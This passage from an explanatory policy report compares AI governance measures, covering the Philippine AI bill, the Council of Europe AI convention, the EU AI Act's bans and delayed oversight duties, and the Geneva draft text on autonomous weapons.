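*Shaping the Blueprint* (Florano, Marfil and colleagues, 2026), a University of the Philippines policy brief, goes through the merged draft section by section. Under the draft, every person would have the right to know that an automated system had made a decision, to get an explanation a layperson can understand, to contest the decision and to have a human review it. The right to a remedy would include opting out. A new Philippine AI Commission would write the detailed rules. Fines would range from ₱100,000 to ₱10 million, and prison terms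 from six months to twelve years. Companies that can document that they followed recognized standards would have some protection.

The rejected rental applicant would be far better off under this draft than under Florida's bill. She could demand an explanation, find the false eviction record and ask a person to remove it. But the brief's list of presumptively high-risk uses includes employment, financial services and healthcare, not housing, so the screening software might not have to pass the strictest checks before it was used on her. Florano and colleagues also want the bill to specify how competent human overseers must be and what resources they need. Without those requirements, the right to human review could lead to the same hurried approvals that worry officials in Washington.

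### Enforcing rights in a country that imports AI

Yanro Ferrer, a sociologist who drafts bills for a member of the House, and the lawyer Edsel Tupaz think Congress is regulating the wrong companies. In the Inquirer's *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines* (2026), they argue that most of the House bills copy the structure of the EU's AI Act, which places many of its duties on AI developers. Europe has such companies and a market large enough to make foreign ones comply. They say the Philippines has no domestic AI industry and may have no practical way to enforce these duties on foreign developers.

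They give the example of a lender that wrongly refuses a borrower credit using a model whose developer is in Shanghai. Philippine regulators cannot easily reach the developer, and blocking a website would not affect a decision made inside a locally registered firm. The lender may also build its own scoring models, supply them to banks and use them on its customers, so it would be hard to classify under a law that sorts firms into developers and users.

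Ferrer and Tupaz would base a firm's duties on what it does at each step. A firm would have to disclose when it is scoring a borrower, submit to an audit when it supplies a model to a bank, and give its reasons when it refuses credit. Existing agencies would enforce these duties in the sectors they know, with the central bank covering lending and the labour department covering software that manages workers. An executive order could start this work before Congress passes a law.

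This is a good argument for regulating whoever uses the system, because both the borrower and the central bank can find the lender. It is a weaker criticism of the bills. Ferrer and Tupaz object that the AI council in several of them could only give advice, but House Bill 2827 would also create a board with regulatory and supervisory powers, according to Manila Bulletin's *Bicol solons back PBBM's call for AI regulatory framework* (2025). The merged draft divides responsibility among everyone in the supply chain according to their role, which partly solves the problem of the lender that fits several categories.

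Existing law also covers more than the Shanghai example suggests. Tupaz explains that the Data Privacy Act of 2012 applies to processing abroad of the personal information of Philippine citizens or residents. A 2022 rule from the privacy regulator requires notification when a decision that significantly affects someone is based solely on automated processing. Collecting a fine from a company in Shanghai would still be difficult, and a lender could try to avoid the notification rule by having an employee sign off on each refusal.

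Ferrer and Tupaz warn more broadly that the Philippines has a long tradition of well-written laws that nobody enforces. The merged draft provides for enforcement through a commission and prison terms, but the commission would need staff. Its initial funding would come from the existing budget of the Department of Information and Communications Technology. Florano and colleagues recommend multi-year appropriations so that the new regulator does not stall at the pilot stage.

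## Binding rights law in Europe: the Council of Europe convention and the EU AI Act

Florida's bills failed and the Philippine ones are still pending, but Europe has produced both a treaty and a statute. The treaty comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the European Union. The statute is the EU's AI Act, which Ferrer and Tupaz think Philippine legislators have copied too closely. More countries have signed up to the treaty, but it does not yet bind any of them. The Act covers only the EU market, but it is much more specific and already lets regulators fine companies.

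### What the convention asks of states

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The convention covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A spreadsheet that ranks job applicants by a fixed formula would probably fall outside this definition, although the US Blueprint would have covered it.

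Articles 7 to 13 of the convention contain seven principles. States must protect human dignity and autonomy, equality, and privacy, ensure transparency and oversight, and hold someone accountable for harm. The last two principles are weaker. States promote reliability "as appropriate", and the convention only calls on them to let developers test new systems under supervision. Most of these articles say that each party "shall adopt or maintain measures" towards some aim. Because a party can "maintain" measures it already has, a government that considers its existing laws good enough can ratify the convention and change very little.

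The articles on remedies are more concrete. If a system could significantly affect human rights, the state must make sure that the system and its use are documented. People affected should get enough information to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed, and they must be able to complain to an authority. The rental applicant with someone else's eviction on her file, for example, cannot dispute a record she has never seen. But she must be given the information only "where appropriate and applicable", and the state must provide a remedy only to the extent that its other international obligations require one. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards and, again where the context makes it appropriate, notice that a person is dealing with a machine. The convention has no equivalent of the Blueprint's right to ask for a human decision-maker.

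Article 16 requires states to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to rights. These measures must take account of how severe and likely the harm is, continue throughout the system's life and leave a written record. States must also assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. In its summary, the Council of Europe describes this clause as allowing "red lines", but the convention does not set any. The clause requires only an assessment, so a government that considers banning emotion recognition in schools and decides against it has complied.

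The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state must either apply the convention's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. The state must declare its choice and can change it at any time. According to the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second. The landlord and the screening company are both private, so the rental applicant's prospects would depend on her government's declaration.

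The convention does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, provided the activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is exempt too, unless the testing could interfere with rights. The convention permits only one reservation, which lets federal states accept the obligations for their central government and merely encourage their constituent states to follow. If the United States ratified on those terms, Florida would not have to change its practices in any area that the US constitution leaves to the states.

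Enforcement is mostly domestic. Each party must have an independent body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance. Each party must also report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can make recommendations but cannot impose penalties, and individuals cannot bring a case to it. A Norwegian whose rights a government algorithm had violated could still go to the European Court of Human Rights under the older European Convention on Human Rights, but an American wronged by the US government could not.

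### One ratification out of five

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. So far only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needs four ratifications, at least three of them from member states. If the last of these came in December 2026, the convention would enter into force in April 2027.

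The convention's signatories include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel. Australia, Mexico and Argentina took part in the negotiations but are not signatories. China did not take part, so it could join only after entry into force, and only if every existing party agreed to invite it.

When the EU ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies through the AI Act. The treaty's practical effect in most of Europe therefore depends on the Act.

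### Ten prohibitions in the AI Act

The AI Act divides the companies and public bodies it regulates mainly into providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, which use it. It covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up edition of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act also sorts systems by risk, from minimal to unacceptable, as Pingen explains in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025).

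Article 5 bans the practices in the top category. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the text as adopted, contained eight of the bans, which have applied since February 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act in July and added the last two bans in the table, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

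| Banned practice | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques | Applies only if the technique distorts their decisions and causes significant harm, or is likely to |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Same test of distortion and significant harm |
| Scoring people over time on their social behaviour or personality | Applies only if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or treatment out of proportion to the behaviour |
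| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Applies only to predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building face recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV | None |
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired data, and some police work |
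| Live face recognition, or other live biometric identification, by police in public places | Three purposes, each with conditions |
| Generating realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent | Covers general-purpose tools only if they lack adequate safeguards |
| Generating child sexual abuse material | Same rule for general-purpose tools; lawful work such as criminal investigation |

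Many of the original bans have exceptions (Smuha, 2025, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*), which make some bans much easier to enforce than others. The scraping ban is the clearest, because a regulator only needs to establish how a company collected its pictures. The ban on manipulation is far harder to apply. The European Commission's guidelines would stop websites from using AI to trick people into spending money (Foo, 2025, *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers*), but they are not binding, and a regulator would still have to prove that the trick changed people's decisions and that the harm was significant.

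The two new bans respond to "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. An app sold for that purpose without reliable proof of consent is now illegal. A general image generator is illegal if users can foreseeably and repeatably make such pictures with it without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. This is a sensible rule for a general-purpose technology, since almost any capable image model could produce the material without safeguards, but regulators and companies will argue about which safeguards are adequate. The ban on use does not cover people acting in a purely personal capacity, because the Act does not count them as deployers. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home would therefore have to be dealt with under criminal law.

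### Human oversight, postponed to 2027

High-risk AI systems remain legal but are subject to heavy duties. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. Tenant screening is not clearly on the list, though a tenant could argue that her screening score amounts to a credit score.

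Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse its recommendations, and they must be able to stop it. The article names automation bias, so providers have to take it into account. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Florano and colleagues found that the Philippine draft lacked this kind of detail.

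None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a few days before then the amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Union said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk decision, was not postponed. But it depends on the postponed rules that classify systems as high-risk, so people probably cannot rely on it before December 2027 either.

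The postponement will last longer for many systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of it. A company therefore has a reason to launch its hiring software by November 2027 and then change it as little as possible. The exemption ends in August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

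The amendments also loosened other duties. Companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support their staff's learning. Companies may also now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias in a wider range of systems, which could help the people the Act protects. The Blueprint called for comparing outcomes between groups, which is difficult for a company that isn't allowed to record who belongs to which group.

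Postponing the duties is defensible if the standards really are missing, because companies would have had to guess what compliance meant. But the delay is awkward for the EU, which told the other signatories in May that it would carry out the convention through the AI Act, then in July postponed the part of the Act that carries out most of it.

### Fines and the regulators

A company that breaks Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Breaches of most other duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures.

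The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, shares enforcement of the Act with national authorities. Since August 2026 it has had enforcement powers over companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents, evaluate the models and request changes, as the index *All 119 EU AI Act articles* sets out, and the Commission can fine the companies. The amendments also made the AI Office the sole regulator of most applications that a model developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise nearly everything else, including a recruitment tool that a smaller firm builds on the same developer's model.

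When the AI Office supervises an application, its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms, though national law may require a judge's permission. They can also order the company to give them access to the system and explain it. If the company refuses to cooperate, the office can charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The office can also close a case by making the company's promises legally binding.

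Enforcement of Article 5 has started slowly. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the fines for breaking them followed six months later. The Future of Privacy Forum describes supervision as highly fragmented and decentralised, and in July 2026 the EU was still citing delays in setting up national authorities as a problem. Without a functioning regulator, a ban depends on companies obeying it voluntarily, which the larger ones may well do given the size of the fines. The AI Office's cases will be easier for outsiders to follow than those of national authorities, because the office must publish its decisions with the company's name and any penalty, while national authorities report their fines to the Commission once a year. The two newest bans had been in force for only three days by 5 December, so it is too early to tell how strictly regulators will interpret them.

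### Live face recognition at a railway station

Suppose police in an EU city want to put cameras outside the main railway station and compare every passing face with a watchlist. The Act calls this real-time remote biometric identification. A traveller who unlocks her phone with her face is only confirming that she owns it, and the high-risk list in the AI Act Explorer shows that the Act treats this separately. The station counts as a public place even if a private company owns it.

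The police may use the cameras only if their country has passed a law that allows it, and only for one of three purposes. They can search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They can try to prevent a terrorist attack or another specific, imminent threat to life. They can also look for a suspect in a serious crime that is on a set list and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list includes murder and armed robbery but not ordinary pickpocketing, so a watchlist of known thieves would be illegal.

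Before switching the cameras on, the police force must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. It also needs authorisation from a judge or an independent authority, and must limit how long it uses the system, where it uses it and whom it looks for. In an emergency, the police can start and request authorisation within 24 hours, but if the judge or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete everything they collected. They must report each use to the regulator and the data protection authority. They may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based on a match alone.

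If the cameras scanned 50,000 people a day and wrongly matched one in 10,000, officers would get five false alerts a day and perhaps no correct ones. Article 14 requires two trained people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. However, this rule starts in December 2027, a system bought before then may have until August 2030 to comply, and national law can waive the rule for police where legislators think it disproportionate. A wrongly matched person can show identification only after the police have stopped them.

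The force could also avoid the ban by recording the footage and searching it the next day. A delay of a few minutes would probably not be enough, since the definition of real-time use includes short delays to prevent such evasion. Searching old footage is a high-risk use with its own, looser authorisation rule, which the EU has postponed along with the other high-risk rules. Until that rule takes effect, these searches fall mainly under data protection law and national law. Even a clear breach of the ban might not lead to a fine, because each member state decides whether regulators can fine its public bodies.

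The convention would fully cover the police force as a public authority, whatever its government had decided about companies. The state would have to protect travellers' privacy, guard against discrimination, assess the risks and give a wrongly stopped traveller a way to complain. It would also have to consider whether to ban live face recognition, but it could decide against a ban and let the police use the technology to search for pickpockets. Britain has signed the convention but left the EU, so it would be in this position if it ratified.

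### The dispute over security exemptions

If the country's intelligence service took over the station cameras and used them only for national security, the AI Act would no longer apply and the country would not have to apply the convention, though passengers would notice no difference. Neither text covers military uses, including autonomous weapons. Critics argue that such exemptions leave out the gravest uses of AI, in which a mistake can deprive someone of liberty or life and secrecy makes the mistake hard to discover. ReNika Moore made a similar objection to the Blueprint's exemptions, but it is stronger here because these texts are supposed to bind governments.

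Governments defend the exemptions for national security and defence on both legal and practical grounds. According to the AI Act's preamble, the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is the better framework for the use of lethal force. The Council of Europe had even less choice about defence, which its founding statute has excluded since 1949. Governments also argue that states would not have joined the convention without the exemptions, and that a treaty that omits intelligence work is better than one that no major power signs.

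The history of the AI Act suggests that governments did insist on their exceptions. In June 2023 the European Parliament backed a complete ban on real-time biometric surveillance. Biometric Update's *Real time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* recounts that the provisional agreement reached after three days of negotiations in December departed from that position. The final law has the three exceptions for police. The convention supports the practical answer less well. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel all signed on the first day, and the exemptions in the text may have been needed to get those signatures. But more than two years later, no individual state has ratified the convention.

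The convention's security exemption is also broader than the AI Act's. The AI Act excludes systems only where their use is "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, so a face recognition system that an army shares with the police is still covered when the police use it. The convention exempts any activity "related to" protecting national security interests. It requires such activities to respect human rights law, but that law already binds the states, so the condition adds little beyond preventing governments from citing the convention as permission to ignore human rights law.

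Leaving out defence is easier to justify than leaving out national security. The law of war already governs how armies use weapons, and states have been discussing autonomous weapons separately in Geneva. Only general human rights law covers domestic surveillance by intelligence services, and people who do not know that a camera has identified them are unlikely to invoke it.

Negotiators could have written a narrower exemption that dropped public notice for intelligence services but kept authorisation by a judge and inspection by officials with security clearance. The AI Act does something similar for the police, whose systems go into a non-public part of the EU database. The EU probably lacked the power to extend this to intelligence services, but the Council of Europe did not have that limit. Its convention already requires independent oversight bodies and could have given them access to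 intelligence work as well.

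## The draft text on autonomous weapons: what it would prohibit and require

The EU left military uses out of its AI Act, arguing that international law was the better framework for lethal force. The closest thing to a dedicated set of international rules on autonomous weapons is a text that states drafted in Geneva between 2024 and 2026. They worked in the Group of Governmental Experts of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which is open to all 128 parties to the convention and decides by consensus. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a "rolling text" and revised it during the talks. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a later preparatory meeting, the group adopted the final version by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings.

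The text is not a treaty and binds nobody, but any later treaty would probably start from it. The group's mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". In November 2026 the CCW's parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

The 18 December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) has five parts, which cover the definition, the law that applies, prohibitions and human control, precautions over a weapon's lifetime, and accountability.

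### The definition

There is no single accepted definition of an autonomous weapon in international discussions (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The December text describes one as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage" (attack) a target without a human operator intervening.

A system still counts as an autonomous weapon if a person has set the parameters of its targets. Without this rule, the definition would cover almost no weapons, because people always do part of the identifying when they decide in advance what an enemy vehicle looks like and load that profile into the weapon. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the Geneva debates, from detecting an object on a sensor to judging that it is a lawful target. If "identify" meant only the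 last of these, a state could argue that its weapon identifies nothing because its lawyers approved the target profile months earlier.

The definition is meant to cover weapons like Israel's Harpy, a munition that flies over an area, compares the radar signals it detects with a library of hostile ones, and attacks any match without human approval. A missile that a pilot fires at a specific radar also homes in by itself, but most delegations consider it outside the definition because the pilot chose the target.

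The definition changed in almost every draft that Sari traces.

| Draft | Wording that changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Can identify, select and engage a target "or support the accomplishment of these tasks" | Might have covered software that only helps people find targets |
| November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | Dropped supporting software; a weapon needed only one of the first two abilities |
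| May 2025 | "select and engage" | Treated identification as part of selection |
| December 2025 | "identify, select, and engage"; "functionally integrated" | Required all three abilities, and a functional link between the components |
| June 2026 | Excludes a system if the people behind the attack determine "the specific target or group of targets" | Left out homing missiles fired at a chosen target |
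| September 2026 (adopted) | "operating together"; "capable of"; "results in loss of life" | Covers looser networks and abilities nobody has used yet, but only if the system can kill |

In den Bosch told the group that "operating together" meant the same as the old wording. Sari disputes this in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). A military weather station may send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the old wording left the station out. Under the new wording, the parts of a weapon may be much more loosely connected. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a vehicle, a program elsewhere classify it, and a launcher somewhere else fire. An hour later, different components may do the same work, so nobody can list in advance everything that belongs to the weapon.

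He thinks "capable" broadens the definition further. Read literally, the word could cover a component that is able to contribute to targeting but never has, so a state might have to legally review surveillance equipment as part of a weapon. It is unclear whether the group intended this. One clear benefit of the wider wording is that an army cannot escape the definition by spreading the three tasks across several machines.

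The adopted definition covers a system that can engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life", and the reference to loss of life narrows it. Under the December text, a weapon could still count if its user only damaged objects or injured people with it. A draft from May 2025 had defined "lethal" as the capacity to cause death, but the chair deleted that as unnecessary. The natural reading of the adopted phrase is that the system must be able to kill, even if it does not kill every time. On that reading, an autonomous weapon built only to injure or stun would fall outside the definition. The phrase also leaves open how directly the weapon must cause the death, for example if it destroys an unstaffed power station and patients in a nearby hospital die.

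States argued hard over the definition. But according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, many delegations pointed out in 2025 that a broad definition would not make every autonomous weapon illegal, because the prohibitions would come in a separate part of the text.

### What the text prohibits

The December text prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that by their nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot comply with international humanitarian law. It also prohibits using autonomous weapons to attack civilians or civilian objects. Existing law already forbids all of this for any weapon.

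The most useful prohibition covers weapons whose effects in an attack cannot be anticipated and limited, as the law requires, "in the circumstances of their use". It turns the general rule against indiscriminate attacks into a practical test of whether the commander knows what the weapon's software will make it do in a particular place. The same drone could be permitted in an empty desert but prohibited in a town.

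Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law fully applies to these weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. If Russia is right, the prohibitions are redundant but harmless, and they could still be useful. Two governments can agree that indiscriminate weapons are illegal but disagree about whether a particular machine is indiscriminate. A shared clause on unpredictable effects would give them a more specific criterion to debate.

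These prohibitions apply only to use. The December text also had a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully, apart from the minimum needed for training and countermeasures. In den Bosch deleted it on 3 September, the day before adoption, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of that day's meeting. He said some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. The deletion weakens the text, because a state could now build and export such a weapon without violating these prohibitions, whereas the mine ban treaty forbids building or exporting mines.

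### Limits on a single mission

The December text calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states "should" take to ensure it. Under these measures, the people responsible for a weapon should be able to anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it can make by itself. These limits partly make up for the lack of supervision. The longer a weapon operates, the more the situation may differ from what the commander knew at launch. A cap on attacks matters because software that mistakes one tractor for a tank will probably repeat the mistake with the next tractor.

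The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human involvement, including by learning while in use. A drone sent to attack tanks could presumably change its route to avoid a storm, but it could not add lorries to its list of targets. States should also make sure that they can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or neutralise itself, so a weapon that destroys itself after an hour would meet this requirement even if nobody could deactivate it before then.

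Another measure would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and restrict it to "military objects". Read literally, the restriction to military objects would also have directed autonomous weapons away from soldiers, who are not objects. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected in August that the latest draft had removed this restriction.

### "Context-appropriate" and "meaningful" control

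The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) prefers "meaningful human control" and still used the phrase in the title of its 18 November statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2026). "Context-appropriate" lets the level of control vary with the situation. Ukraine defended this idea in the final session, and it is sensible up to a point, since a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile cannot supervise each shot as closely as a drone operator watching a road. But a government could call almost any level of control appropriate. "Meaningful" at least implies a minimum, though it does not define one.

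There is a deeper disagreement about what control is for. The December text calls for human judgement and control to ensure that the weapon is used lawfully. If machines came to obey the law of war more reliably than soldiers do, that reasoning would support less control, and Russia already argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. The ICRC (2022) objects on ethical grounds that these weapons replace human decisions about life and death with sensors and software. On this view, a person should decide whether to kill even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. The Geneva wording was probably easier to agree on because it does not commit states to that view.

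The chair sent the paragraphs on human control to an informal meeting on the evening of 3 September. When he presented the adopted text the following week, he referred to "control and human judgment". If the text uses the same word order, "human" may no longer apply to "control", and a state could argue that automated safeguards provide enough control as long as a person exercises judgement at some point. Russia wants to go further and leave the forms of control entirely to each state.

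### Legal review, testing and bias

Before deploying an autonomous weapon, states should check whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to review new weapons, but some states have not joined it. Ukraine told the group that some of those states have effective review procedures while some parties have none.

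States should also review later modifications. This is important for software because an update can change what a drone attacks without visibly changing the drone. In December the test was whether the modification had a "significant impact" on how the weapon finds and attacks targets or on its expected effects. In the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), from earlier in the final week, Britain proposes replacing "significant" with "material", a term familiar to the lawyers who do these reviews. In den Bosch then used "material" throughout the draft.

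The text encourages states to exchange review practices voluntarily. It says states should take all these precautions "in addition to their legal obligations". The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) wanted that phrase deleted because it thinks the precautions should become the basis for legal rules.

Under the December text, testing should include realistic simulations of a weapon in the conditions where armed forces expect to use it. Mexico argued that tests had to reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Britain wanted simulations only "when necessary", arguing that other methods may establish how a weapon will perform.

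The dispute over predictability went on longer. The December text required only that people understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and likely effects. By July, the draft also required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which the ICRC considered essential. In September, Australia, France and Singapore wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently", and Britain pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning. The chair's draft of 3 September kept the disputed terms and explained them further, but required only that the weapon "can be understood", because the chair thought actual understanding was difficult to ensure.

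The words on predictability and reliability were reportedly removed on the last day, along with the December references to ethical considerations and to a human assessment of legal obligations. This is consistent with In den Bosch's summary of the adopted text, in which he described a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects but did not mention predictability or ethics. Austria complained at the same meeting that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

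The change could matter a lot in practice. An engineer can measure how often a weapon misidentifies vehicles and compare the result with an agreed limit. It is much harder to test whether an officer could have understood the weapon, and a well-understood weapon can still be unreliable.

The December text also asks states to prevent and reduce bias in data and automation bias "as much as possible". Ukraine wanted the stricter word "must" because it considers reducing bias one of the precautions the law already requires in an attack.

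### Responsibility for mistakes

Under the December text, states and individuals remain responsible at all times, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". This addresses the accountability problem that Human Rights Watch raised in 2012. States must operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and should provide clear interfaces, instructions and training.

This rules out blaming the software, but the text gives no rule for dividing responsibility among the people involved. If a drone destroys a bus because of an error in its training data, the officer who launched it may have followed every instruction, and the engineer may never have heard of the mission.

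States must also have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents that may have broken the law. "Internal" means that the army that used the weapon, or its government, would investigate. On 3 September the chair shortened this paragraph of the draft to avoid "interfering in internal matters". The December text does not require states to report incidents to other states or to let anyone inspect their weapons.

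### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC's stricter proposal would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and would regulate the rest. The ICRC (2026) stresses that it does not aim to ban all autonomous weapons.

The Geneva text is fairly close to the ICRC's ban on unpredictable weapons, because it prohibits using an autonomous weapon when its effects cannot be anticipated and limited. It does not ban targeting people, so an army could send an autonomous weapon to find and attack enemy soldiers, though not civilians.

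In August the ICRC proposed a paragraph to close that gap. It would prohibit weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person and weapons whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which using such weapons would not risk breaking the law, because a soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. The quoted wording closely follows the CCW's definition of a mine.

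The ICRC draws its line according to what the sensor looks for, which is a good distinction. A tank is almost always a military object and looks like one, but a soldier's legal status can change in a second, and a raised hand may be the only sign. People can still die in either kind of attack, since destroying a tank kills its crew, who could also have been trying to surrender.

The ICRC makes a similar argument for restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus becomes a lawful target when it carries troops and stops being one when it returns to civilian use, but a weapon with an old target profile could still attack it.

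The ICRC (2026) also argues that some of the most effective bans came before a weapon was widely used, and cites the ban on blinding lasers. That precedent supports acting soon on weapons that target people, but it does not fit missile-defence guns, which navies have used for more than forty years.

### A drone over a ten-kilometre square

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search a 10 km by 10 km area for 30 minutes and attack any armoured vehicle it finds. The drone is an autonomous weapon under every version of the definition. The commander chose the type of target, but the drone will choose the specific vehicle, and attacking it could kill the crew. The June exclusion for a "group of targets" should not apply, because Sari treats a weapon that searches for members of a chosen category as the standard example of an autonomous weapon.

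The mission already has limits on target type, time and area. To follow the December measures, the commander would also need to limit the number of attacks and make sure the drone could be switched off or would disable itself. The drone's software should not be able to add new kinds of target. The ICRC would probably allow a drone like this, since armoured vehicles are military by nature and its target profile does not include people.

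The difficult question is who verifies the target. The law of war requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to check that the target is military. According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that the operator must finish this check before launch. Sari replies that the operator can't finish it by then, because nobody yet knows which vehicle the drone will find, and that the duty therefore continues until the drone has found it. An armoured ambulance travelling at 40 km/h covers 20 km in half an hour, so one that was far from the square at launch could be in the middle of it before the mission ends.

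Sari's view seems right, and it means that either the machine does part of the checking or a person confirms each vehicle before the attack. The December text gives no figures, so whether 30 minutes is too long would depend on the roads and on what the commander knew about civilian and medical traffic.

### A missile-defence gun

The American Phalanx, a radar-guided naval gun that entered service in 1980, searches for threats, evaluates them and fires without operator input during the engagement, so it seems to fit the December definition. But Britain argued in 2018 that Phalanx detects targets using parameters its controller has set, rather than both detecting and selecting them by its own reasoning.

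Under the adopted wording, whether the gun is covered depends on what it can shoot at. A gun that could hit only incoming missiles would kill nobody, so it probably wouldn't be covered. One that could also shoot down a crewed aircraft would be covered because it could kill people, even if its crew used it only against missiles.

The answer matters little because missile-defence guns easily meet most of the duties. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) explains that existing missile-defence systems have simple, fixed target profiles and a user nearby who understands the surroundings and can switch them off. If someone mounted the same gun on an unmanned vehicle and sent it through a town, it would lose most of these advantages, even with the same software.

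### Software that proposes targets

Suppose that software compares phone records with satellite images and sends an officer a list of buildings to attack. The officer approves a building, and a pilot bombs it. The system as a whole is not an autonomous weapon, because the software does not attack anything itself and a person intervenes before the attack. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), similarly describes as an assistant any AI that points out objects to an operator but cannot respond to them.

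The draft of August 2024 might have covered this software through its wording on "support", but the group dropped that wording in November. The adopted text could still cover some of it. If the same program sends its results directly to a drone that attacks without human approval, the program and the drone are "operating together". If an officer has to approve each target, the program is probably not covered.

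However, the definition sets no minimum for what counts as human intervention. An officer who spends ten seconds on each building counts as intervening, just like one who spends an hour. This creates the same perverse incentive as the US guidance on AI in hiring, under which a human review can exempt a tool from the stricter rules. The lack of a minimum also means that the Geneva clause on automation bias does not apply to the officer with the list of buildings, who is probably more exposed to that bias than anyone.

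Leaving this software out is defensible. The CCW regulates weapons, and a definition that covered every program used in choosing targets would include much of the software in a modern headquarters. The law of war still requires the officer to verify the building and weigh the expected harm to civilians. But states could have added a separate duty to give officers enough time and information to reject a proposal, without calling the software a weapon.

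### Reported uses in war

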